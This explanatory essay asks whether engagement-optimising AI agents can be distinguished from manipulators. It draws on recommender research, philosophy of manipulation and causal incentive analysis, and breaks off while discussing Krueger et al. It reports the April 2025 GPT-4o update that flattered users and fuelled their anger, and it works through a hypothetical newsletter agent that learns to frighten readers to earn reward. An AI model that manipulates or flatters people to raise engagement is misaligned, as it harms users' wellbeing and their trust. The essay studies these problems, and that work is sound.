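# Can AI agents that optimise for engagement be told apart from manipulators in practice?

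## How an AI agent learns from its audience

An engagement-optimising agent is an AI system that chooses or writes content, observes how people respond to it, and changes its later choices to get more of that response. The content may be a news feed, an advert, an email or a reply in a chat. The most familiar examples are recommender systems, which select and personalise what people see on social networks, news sites and music services. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace them to the 1990s in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. For most of their history, recommender systems could only choose among things that people had made. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write the content they test.

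Some agents now run most of the cycle themselves. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes an agent that looks for topics, writes guides to AI tools and social media posts promoting them, collects the reactions, and rewrites its own rules for the next batch. A person approves the outline and the finished text. In *CORAL* (2026), a language model under human supervision adjusts the controls of live recommenders on two large platforms, a job engineers have usually done.

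Editors and shopkeepers have always learned from their audiences, and most of that learning is harmless. But the same method can reveal what unsettles people, or what they will do out of habit, just as well as what they find useful. It is not obvious that anyone looking at a running system could tell which of these it had found.

### Once round the loop

The agent produces several versions of a message, called variants, and sends them to different people so that it can compare their responses. It records what each recipient does, updates how it chooses what to send next, and repeats the process.

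The agent records an engagement metric, a count of observed behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits that serves as the measure of success. This count is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the designer cares about. Designers accept proxies because the outcome they want is rare or slow to appear. Advertisers on Facebook generally want sales, but so few people who see an advert go on to buy that Meta's engineers trained their advert-writing model on clicks instead, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. But engagement is an ambiguous signal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to an item because it angers them, click on it to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation, and all of this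 counts as engagement. Aggregated clicks and views also over-represent quick emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026).

The simplest way to compare variants is an A/B test, which assigns people to variants at random and compares the results. Suppose 5,000 people get an email with one subject line and 5,000 get it with another, and 24 per cent of the first group open it, compared with 27 per cent of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand such tests. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in age, mood and everything else, so the only other explanation is the subject line. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) sets out this reasoning. *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*,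 a medical paper, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Google run tens of thousands of experiments each year, mostly unnoticed.

An A/B test can show which variant worked better only if people were assigned to the variants at random. Upworthy, an American media site, showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* collects 32,487 of these experiments, but Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) later warned in *Author Correction* that a technical fault may have spoiled the random assignment in 22 per cent of them. Even a sound A/B test does not show why one variant worked better.

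A test that splits readers evenly between two subject lines sends the weaker one to half of them until the test ends. A bandit algorithm reduces that share by shifting readers towards better-performing variants during the test. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them must divide his coins between trying each one and playing whichever has paid best so far. A contextual bandit also uses information about each person, so it can choose different variants for different readers. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives news recommendation as an example. Each article is a machine, a click is the payout, and the context can include the visitor's past activity, demographic details and location.

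The general name for the payout is reward: the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. A text generator can write far more variants than it has readers to try them on, so engineers often add a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a text will get. The one that Jiang and colleagues built learned from pairs of adverts that differed only in their text, where one had drawn a higher rate of clicks. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores that such a model gives to texts a and b. Training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the recorded wins as closely as possible:

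P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an option that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model can be quite inaccurate and still increase engagement. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, used one to pick email subject lines at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. It identified the more-clicked line of a pair only about 67 per cent of the time, yet visits rose by 1 per cent.

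The agent may update by sending the variant with the highest predicted score, or by adding a rule to its own written instructions, as the guide-writing agent does. Engineers may also change the model itself through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

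### A health newsletter

A company might use an agent to write a daily health newsletter for 10,000 subscribers. The agent's score for each issue combines the number of subscribers who open the email with the number who return to the newsletter's website within two days. In its first weeks, the agent runs many tests, sending each of two variants to half the subscribers. Three of these tests might produce the following results, which use invented figures.

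| What differed | Variant A | Variant B | Opened (A, B) | Returned (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Vitamin supplements | Better sleep | 24%, 31% | 11%, 12% |
| Subject line, same article | "Causes of interrupted sleep" | "Why you wake at 3 a.m." | 27%, 33% | 12%, 12% |
| Last line, same article on headaches | "Most headaches pass. See a doctor if yours keep coming back." | "Some headaches are the first sign of something serious. Tomorrow: which ones." | 29%, 29% | 11%, 17% |

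The agent learns from the topic test that these readers would rather hear about sleep than supplements, so it writes more about sleep. It learns from the subject lines that a concrete phrase persuades more people to open the email than a general one. A good human editor would want to know both. The agent also learns from the headache article which worries bring readers back. The two versions give the same facts until the last line, and the same share of people open each, but about 50% more readers return after the one that leaves them wondering whether their headache is dangerous. An agent that acts on this will end more issues the same way, and after a month most of them might end with a symptom and a promise, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

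For a post about a health alert, the Nextdoor reward model preferred the post's own opening words to ChatGPT's summary. Zeng and colleagues think this was because the opening words showed how urgent the matter was. The model may have learned which wording works better, or it may have learned that worrying readers gets their attention. If the alert is real, urgency is part of the message, and a sensible reader would want it at the top.

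The guide-writing agent seems to have learned only about topics and wording. It found that posts did worse when they repeated a recent topic, and better when they opened with a line about the reader or the tool rather than the author. Its score gave one point for a reaction, two for a share and three for a comment. Since readers had to comment a keyword to receive the guide, a high score mostly meant that many people had asked for it, which is a fairly innocent goal. Hernandez and colleagues add that none of these figures measures whether anyone learned anything.

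### Choosing, writing and conversing

How far this learning can go depends on what the agent is free to change. In the narrowest arrangement, it only chooses among existing items. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports that picking news stories for individual visitors produced 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes Yahoo's front page, where human editors maintained the pool of articles and the algorithm decided which one to highlight. Such an algorithm can favour the most alarming story in the pool but cannot make it more alarming.

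An agent that writes new items has no such ceiling. Meta's tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and training pushed its model to maximise, on average,

predicted click score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text),

where β and α set how heavily each penalty weighs. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write adverts that were too long. The drift penalty keeps the text close to what the model would have written before this training. Neither refers to what an advert does to its reader beyond the click. In a trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the new model raised the click rate from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 per cent compared with one that only imitated good adverts. Two checks remained in place: the advertiser still decided which versions to run, and the model had trained only once, on past results. Jiang and colleagues propose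 feeding the results of its own adverts back into training as a way to refine it.

A newsletter's author waits a day for figures, whereas a chatbot talking with one person gets an answer within seconds and can adapt its next sentence to it. If the product keeps a memory, the chatbot can also draw on what the person confided earlier. None of this requires a change to the model itself. Between versions, developers can use ratings from a great many conversations to train the next model, changing how it talks to everybody.

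The newsletter's problem arises wherever the adaptation occurs. A person reading the table can see that one test concerned a topic and another a fear, but the agent has only texts, percentages and a procedure for producing more of whatever scored well. It learns the headache lesson from the same data as the sleep lesson and applies both through the same update. A closer look at the log does not help much, because a frightened reader's return visit is recorded in the same way as a visit from someone with recurring headaches who came back for a useful answer. If learning what readers want differs from working on their fears, the metric does not capture the difference, and something else has to distinguish the third lesson from the other two.

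### What the owner meant

The intention of an agent's owner does not reliably separate manipulation from other engagement in practice, because the agent learns only from a metric chosen to represent that intention. Judged by intention, a company that sets out to frighten its readers manipulates them and one that wants to inform them does not, whatever its newsletter contains. Whether manipulation requires an intention at all is a separate dispute about definitions. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how designers usually identify an outcome they want, turn it into a concept, find a metric for the concept, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. If a company that wants calm, well-informed subscribers and a company that wants hooked ones both chose opens and return visits as their metric, they would run the same agent and get the same headache articles.

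Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger "in ways that were not intended", according to OpenAI. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift, since such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This explanation does not require anyone at the company to have wanted angrier users. The update had done well in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users were more likely to return daily to the new version, and that the company released it although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it felt off. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

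A sincere statement of aims does not remove the ambiguity either. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold people's attention. It also says that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. Returning often does show that, but the version that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025 had also done well on daily returns.

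Bad intentions are also an unreliable sign of manipulation. A company that hopes to keep its subscribers anxious, but whose agent learns only that they like articles about sleep, has hardly manipulated anyone yet. Intentions do matter for blame, as does what the owner knew and let continue. What the owner knows depends partly on how the agent stores what it learns. The guide-writing agent keeps its lessons as written rules, which its operator can read and overrule. If the newsletter agent wrote down "end on an unexplained symptom", an editor could delete the rule. If training had instead built the same lesson into the model's parameters, the editor would have no written rule to find and would have to notice the pattern in the newsletters themselves.

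## What would make influence manipulative

An editor who noticed that most issues now ended with a symptom and a promise would still have to decide whether this was manipulation or just effective writing, and her definition of manipulation would affect what she changed. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. If manipulation means influence that the user cannot see, the assistant may only need to explain how it works. If manipulation is a kind of social pressure, an explanation would change little, because the user already noticed the shaming. Klenk expects people with different definitions to build different products. The hidden-influence definition remains common in technical work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines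 AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from him, so it tests an interface that discloses the steering.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, even between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four features that the competing definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper concentrates on systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting it, so its criteria suit the case of the newsletter, whose owner never asked for readers to be frightened.

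A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's action, through the user's mood, to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that mood. In the newsletter, such a path runs from the last line of the headache article, through the reader's worry, to the return visit. But another runs from a useful article, through the reader's growing trust in the newsletter, to the same return visit. The criterion therefore covers useful articles as well as frightening ones, provided they work by changing what the reader thinks or feels.

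Carroll and colleagues concede that it is often unclear what belongs in such a diagram, partly because a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. They also concede that a system with an incentive to manipulate may have too little data or training to act on it, and that a system can manipulate without an incentive. For example, a language model may copy manipulative writing from its training text although nothing in its objective rewards manipulation.

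Intent is meant to separate a system that reliably pursues an influence from one that produces it by accident. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. They review several ways to make this precise, including one that borrows from criminal law and has four conditions: the system had an alternative, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

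By this standard, the newsletter agent intends the return visits. It could have sent the reassuring ending instead, it can count visits, it predicts from its test results that the alarming line will bring more of them, and more visits raise its score. But it does not intend the fear, because it cannot observe fear. An agent built on a language model might come closer to intending the fear if its working notes included a line like "worried readers come back".

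Another proposal is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. If alarming endings stopped bringing readers back, the newsletter agent would drop them, which again suggests that it is pursuing visits. Intent is still hard to establish, because researchers disagree on what counts as planning and cannot directly inspect a language model's picture of the world. Yet a definition that leaves out intent is too broad, since it would count a system as a manipulator for trying something harmful once, at random. The agent's first test of the headache ending was a random try of this sort, but using such endings for a month is a pattern.

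Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Researchers could ask people whether they know what a system is doing, or test how well they understand it. But people may be mistaken about the system, asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes, and even its designers may not understand what it has learned.

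It is also unclear which fact has to be hidden for influence to be covert. Any subscriber can see that the headache article ends on a teaser, but few would guess that the teaser had beaten a reassuring ending in an experiment on people like them. The article is therefore covert only if being unaware of the experiment is enough. By that standard, the article about sleep is covert too, since the agent chose its topic in the same way.

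Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply it, researchers would have to estimate how people would have changed without the system. A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because people's views and moods shift anyway, often for the better. It is also hard to define "without the system", which for a social media feed could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Researchers would then have to decide which changes are bad, and this is bound to be controversial, particularly for political beliefs.

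The newsletter is an easier case because the A/B test includes a comparison group, the subscribers who received the reassuring ending. If the company had measured worry as well as visits, it could estimate how much the alarming line worried readers. It would still have to weigh a subscriber who lost a night's sleep against another who was frightened into seeing a doctor in time. The alarming version seems likely to have harmed some readers, particularly since it leaves out the advice to see a doctor, but this can't be established from the log.

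Of the four criteria, only harm clearly separates the headache ending from a good article about sleep. The agent may have an incentive to change readers' minds with either, it intends the visits that both produce, and it chose both through the same hidden tests. But harm is also the criterion that depends most on the values of whoever applies it.

### Hidden influence and its critics

A stricter definition of covertness might work better. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. They think this explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated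 them. Rational persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open.

The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or it may be personal. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A newsletter agent that sent alarming endings only to subscribers who had responded to earlier scares would fit the definition well in two respects, because it would exploit a weakness and the subscribers could not see that they had been selected. An agent that sent everyone the same ending would fit less well. Neither fits completely unless someone intends the influence, and nobody at the newsletter does.

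Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This can work even if Janice sees exactly what he is doing. In another example, Zaire, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday, sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

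Klenk also objects to what the hidden-influence view implies. If an influence isn't manipulation when its target sees through it, then whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. This seems to make customers partly responsible for preventing their own manipulation, and it may encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

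Susser and colleagues have an answer to the examples. They suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other consideration, so the decision is their own. This is plausible for a subscriber who notices a teaser and closes the email, but knowing about an influence does not always weaken it. The argument is less plausible for Zaire, or for a subscriber with health anxiety who knows that the last line is a hook and still lies awake.

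### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure.

The idea of bypassing reason is hard to apply to a newsletter. Taken literally, it covers little except the fictional versions of hypnosis and subliminal advertising. If it covers every influence other than rational argument, it includes graphic smoking warnings and even dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as hidden influence is an attempt to find a definition between these two.

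The trickery account fits the headache article better. On this view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, attention to something irrelevant, or an emotion that the situation does not warrant. Some headaches are the first sign of something serious, so a reader with an ordinary headache could believe nothing false and still come away much more frightened than the risk justifies.

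Some philosophers who favour the trickery view think the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others think it must actually be faulty. Only the second version can apply to the newsletter agent, because the agent has no opinion about how frightened a reader should be. An editor applying that version would need to know how dangerous headaches are, which is a medical question with an answer.

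The pressure view is meant to cover nagging, sulking and peer pressure, which involve no obvious trick. Manipulators who use these tactics make it unpleasant to refuse, but not so unpleasant that refusing becomes unreasonable. A message that made subscribers feel guilty for leaving would apply this kind of pressure, but the headache ending does not.

Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this account will convince others. It also describes philosophers who doubt that any definition can work. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, thinks that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, an editor should expect some endings to be neither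 clearly manipulative nor clearly innocent.

### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's definition, someone who tries to get you to do something acts manipulatively if he disregards whether his method reveals to you any reasons you may have for doing it. He need not hide anything or want you to make a mistake. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he tells you is true.

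Klenk's 2021 definition requires someone who intends to influence another person. His *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) replaces the intention with a function. YouTube's recommender has the function of keeping people watching, whatever any individual engineer intended. It counts as manipulative because the aim of showing viewers a reason to watch doesn't help explain which video it offers.

A system that only maximises clicks fits this description almost perfectly. Whether an article gave readers a good reason to come back affects the newsletter agent's choices only if it changes how many did.

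The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a very similar algorithm, which tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. The entry lists several ways to classify it. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intended, keep the requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also accept Klenk's view, or call the algorithm manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This last option fits the newsletter quite well, since the company could have foreseen that scoring a health newsletter on return visits might lead it to worry readers.

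Klenk's definition is problematic because it fits everything the agent does. The agent sends articles about sleep because they score well, so on a strict reading they are as manipulative as the headache ending. Klenk seems willing to accept results like this, since he also considers a politician manipulative if she gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks the arguments will win the election. Critics can fairly reply that the definition counts too much as manipulative. It would also cover a novelist who ends every chapter of a thriller on a threat because this keeps people reading, and a newspaper editor who chooses a catchy headline simply because it sells.

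The thriller is easier to defend than the headline. Klenk allows that people often have good reasons for feelings and actions that involve no deliberation. Someone who buys a thriller wants suspense, so suspense is a reason to turn the page, and a novelist who provides it may well care about giving readers what they came for. The headline has no such defence if the editor looked only at sales. Klenk could still call the headline harmless, because he does not treat "manipulative" as a moral verdict. He suspects, for example, that parents are often right to manipulate young children. But if the word applies to everything the newsletter agent sends, it doesn't help anyone decide which endings to remove.

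Klenk recognises the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. As a first step towards a usable test, he suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An editor who wanted to show subscribers what was worth their time would probably also have chosen sleep over vitamin supplements, and might have chosen the concrete subject line too. But she would not have replaced advice about when to see a doctor with a teaser. Unlike the bare definition, the comparison therefore singles out the headache ending. However, somebody has to judge what reasons the readers have, and the agent's data contain no such judgement.

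### What clicks reveal

A defender of the newsletter could object that readers have already made this judgement. Economists often treat people's choices as the best evidence of what they want, an idea known as revealed preference. In the headache test, more subscribers came back after the alarming ending, and all of them were free to ignore the email or unsubscribe. An editor who overrules them may just be replacing their taste with hers.

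Sarah Skwire made a similar point against the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had called many ordinary sales techniques manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggested that they did so because they thought the resulting choices were too irrational for anyone to make freely. A complaint about manipulation can become an excuse for disregarding what people choose, especially people outside the elite.

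Everyone who communicates adapts to an audience. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) points out that a passenger who shouts at a driver to watch out is trying to influence him. A politician who seeks votes is doing what democracy requires. Some AI systems are useful only if they change their users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

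Appealing to emotion is not wrong in itself either. Pictures of diseased lungs frighten smokers, but the danger is real. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose for themselves, and that much of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Anyone who claims that a technology has taken away people's autonomy would therefore need evidence of that loss, not only of manipulation.

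These are good arguments against treating all adaptation, or all appeals to emotion, as manipulation, but they do not show that people want whatever they click on. A customer may keep paying for a subscription only because they cannot find out how to cancel it. Someone may finish a long series of videos mainly because they have already spent hours on it. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the more radical people she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but who keeps browsing and comes away more resentful. Carroll and colleagues note that social media companies have had to push clickbait and angry posts down in their feeds, even though such posts attract engagement.

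Marianne's case also answers Skwire's worry about elites, because the judgement that conflicts with Marianne's clicks may be her own. A company could find out by asking. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that a company could ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. An influence has a user's reflective endorsement if he still approves of it after learning how it worked and thinking it over. The newsletter's owner could tell subscribers that the agent chose the last line because it brought more people back than a reassuring one. Those who had learned about sleep in the same way would probably not mind, but those who had spent the evening worrying about a headache might.

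Asking users what they want has its own problems. Platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and it may be wrong to provide a few of the things users want. The influence may also have changed the person who is answering. After a month of alarming endings, a subscriber might sincerely say that any sensible person needs daily warnings, but he would approve of them partly because the endings had influenced him.

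All communicators adapt, but the newsletter agent does so without some of the restraints on a human. A doctor can usually see when she has frightened a patient, and she can decide not to use a phrase that would work. The agent cannot see fear and has no reason to hold back, and it can repeat a successful phrase to 10,000 people the next morning. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney is concerned about the scale on which language models could mislead people, and he argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans.

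### Four borderline cases

The accounts agree more about particular cases than their definitions suggest. Suppose the newsletter company runs four agents, and each keeps whatever raises its count.

- One tests two accurate subject lines for the same article about sleep and sends the one that more people open.
- Another publishes the true story of a medical discovery in instalments and stops each one just before something happens.
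- A third runs a chatbot on the company's website. When a user says goodbye, it replies that he is leaving just as it was getting to know him.
- The last sends the alarming headache ending only to subscribers who came back after earlier scares.

The last agent is the clearest manipulator. Its influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness, and it produces more fear than the facts warrant. Every account except the pressure view counts it as manipulative. The headline test and the instalments are manipulative only on Klenk's view. Readers of the instalments can see the device and probably enjoy it. The chatbot's goodbye is a clear example of manipulation on the pressure view, but someone who thinks that manipulation must be hidden may have to conclude that it isn't manipulative, because most users will notice the appeal to guilt.

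The table applies each criterion and account to the four cases. For hidden influence, it leaves out the requirement that someone intend the influence, because otherwise none of the four would qualify.

| | Plain headline test | Cliffhanger | Guilt at sign-off | Alarm aimed at anxious readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change the reader's state of mind | Slight: curiosity | Yes: suspense | Yes: guilt | Yes: fear |
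| Intent | Yes, for opens | Yes, for return visits | Yes, for longer chats | Yes, for return visits |
| Covertness | Test hidden, wording plain | Test hidden, device plain | Test hidden, appeal usually plain | Test and targeting hidden |
| Harm | Unlikely | Slight: some lost time | Possible: unease, lost time | Likely: needless fear |
| Manipulative as hidden influence? | No | No | Only if the user does not notice | Yes |
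| Manipulative as trickery? | No | No | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, if the fear exceeds the risk |
| Manipulative as pressure? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulative as indifference to reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

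## When the objective rewards changing the audience

Making users feel guilty for signing off and alarming anxious readers both work by changing how a person feels, and philosophers may never agree on which of them counts as manipulation. Computer scientists have tried to draw a boundary that does not depend on that word, by asking where a system's reward comes from. The user state is the set of moods, beliefs, habits and preferences that affect how a user will respond next. A system learns from its audience when it estimates this state and takes it as given, and engineers its audience when it earns some of its reward by changing the state. The newsletter agent is learning if it detects that a subscriber sleeps badly and sends him articles about sleep, but it is engineering if it sends articles that make him worry about his sleep because worried readers visit more often.

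The formal version comes from research on predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Power* (2022) separates learning from steering, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) writes them as two parts of one sum. Suppose a platform runs a model φ and is considering a new model θ. Let D(φ) be how people behave under the old model, and D(θ) how they behave once they have reacted to the new one. If Risk is the model's average error, then

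Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's error on people as they are, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people changing, and reducing it is steering. The equation holds for any model because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. But a company that measures only the total cannot tell which part improved.

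### Following the path to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives exact rules for causal influence diagrams, the kind of drawing that showed how readers' worry brought them back to the newsletter. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

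Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect what he clicks on next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by first showing him posts that provoke strong emotions.

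Such an incentive to change something for the sake of reward is a control incentive, and its formal definition asks a hypothetical question. Imagine that the system, while following its best policy, could choose its effect on the user's opinion separately from everything else its posts do. If that choice would change the reward it can expect, it has a control incentive over the opinion. In symbols, with U for the reward and O(d) for the opinion that some other posts d would have produced, the condition is

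E[U with the opinion set to O(d)] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward.

Whatever the numbers are, the incentive can exist only if there is such a chain. The chain does not guarantee the incentive, and the diagram does not show how strong it would be.

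### A two-day example

Suppose the newsletter agent chooses either a useful or an alarming article each morning and earns a point for every minute a subscriber reads. Readers spend 10 minutes on a useful article, whether they are calm or anxious, and it leaves them calm. A calm reader spends 8 minutes on an alarming article, which leaves him anxious half the time. If he becomes anxious, he spends 16 minutes on an alarming article the next day. Everyone starts calm, and the agent can tell from a reader's behaviour whether he has become anxious.

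An agent that counts only today's minutes sends the useful article, because 10 is more than 8. For an agent that counts two days, sending the useful article twice earns 20 minutes. Starting with the alarming article earns 8 minutes on the first day. On the second day, half the readers are calm and spend 10 minutes on the useful article, while the other half are anxious and spend 16 minutes on another alarming article, for an average of 13. The total is 8 + 13 = 21, so the two-day agent starts with the alarming article.

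| First article | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total | Total if every reader stayed calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Alarming | 8 | 13 | 21 | 18 |

The last column scores each plan on readers as they were, so it gives the learning part of the sum. The alarming article scores worse on that part, and its total is higher only because making some readers anxious adds 3 minutes.

In a diagram of the one-day agent, an arrow runs from the article to the reader's mood, but none runs from the mood to the reward, because the next day's minutes do not count. Adding a second day connects the mood to the reward. The company could make that change by deciding to value its subscribers over a longer period, without anyone mentioning fear.

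The chain does not guarantee that the agent will frighten anyone. If an anxious reader spent only 13 minutes on the second alarming article, starting with an alarming article would earn 19.5, less than starting with the useful one. The control incentive would still exist, because an agent that could send the useful article and still leave half its readers anxious would earn 21.5. But the only available way of making readers anxious would lose more than it gained.

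The result also depends on personalisation. If the agent could not tell who was anxious, it would have to send everyone the same article on the second day. The alarming article would average 12 minutes, for a total of 20, and the agent would gain no extra minutes by frightening people.

### What the log would show

One reader who became anxious received an alarming article on Monday and read for 8 minutes. On Tuesday he received another and read for 16. An analyst who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that the agent had found someone who likes stories about medical dangers.

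That might even be true. Suppose that half of all subscribers have always enjoyed medical mysteries but need one article to get used to the style. They read the first for 8 minutes and the second for 16, and nobody becomes anxious. The log would contain the same numbers, but the agent would have discovered a preference and should go on serving it, whereas in the original version it caused a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed him.

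A randomised experiment would not distinguish between the two explanations. If the company withheld Monday's alarming article from some readers, they would spend 8 minutes on Tuesday's, which would show that Monday's article caused the increase. But it could have done so either by frightening readers or by introducing them to something they like. To find out which, the company would need evidence about readers' state of mind as well as their behaviour.

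*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a simpler example of how much a log can leave out. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, although only Alice is likely to want an article about the federal government.

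When engagement rises, there is often a serious possibility that the recommender has learned what a user already liked rather than changed his tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that seldom shows someone a category of content gets little evidence about whether he likes it. A temporary campaign that shows him more of it provides that evidence, and the feed may stay different after the campaign ends. Engagement can then remain higher because the feed better matches what he already wanted. It could also remain higher because the campaign gave him a new taste.

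### What simulated recommenders learned

Nobody can read a real user's preferences directly, so researchers first studied this problem with simulated users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would exploit an incentive that its designers had meant to keep it from pursuing. Designers usually try to prevent this by making the system myopic, so that it pursues only immediate reward and has no reason to make changes that would increase its reward later.

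The tests used deliberately tiny problems. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time. An agent that cooperates is giving up present reward to improve its own future, just as the two-day newsletter agent does when it gives up 2 minutes on Monday.

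Ordinary myopic learners nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, cooperation often took over, particularly in large populations. Each learner still pursued only immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to be benefiting from having cooperated the round before, so they scored well and were copied.

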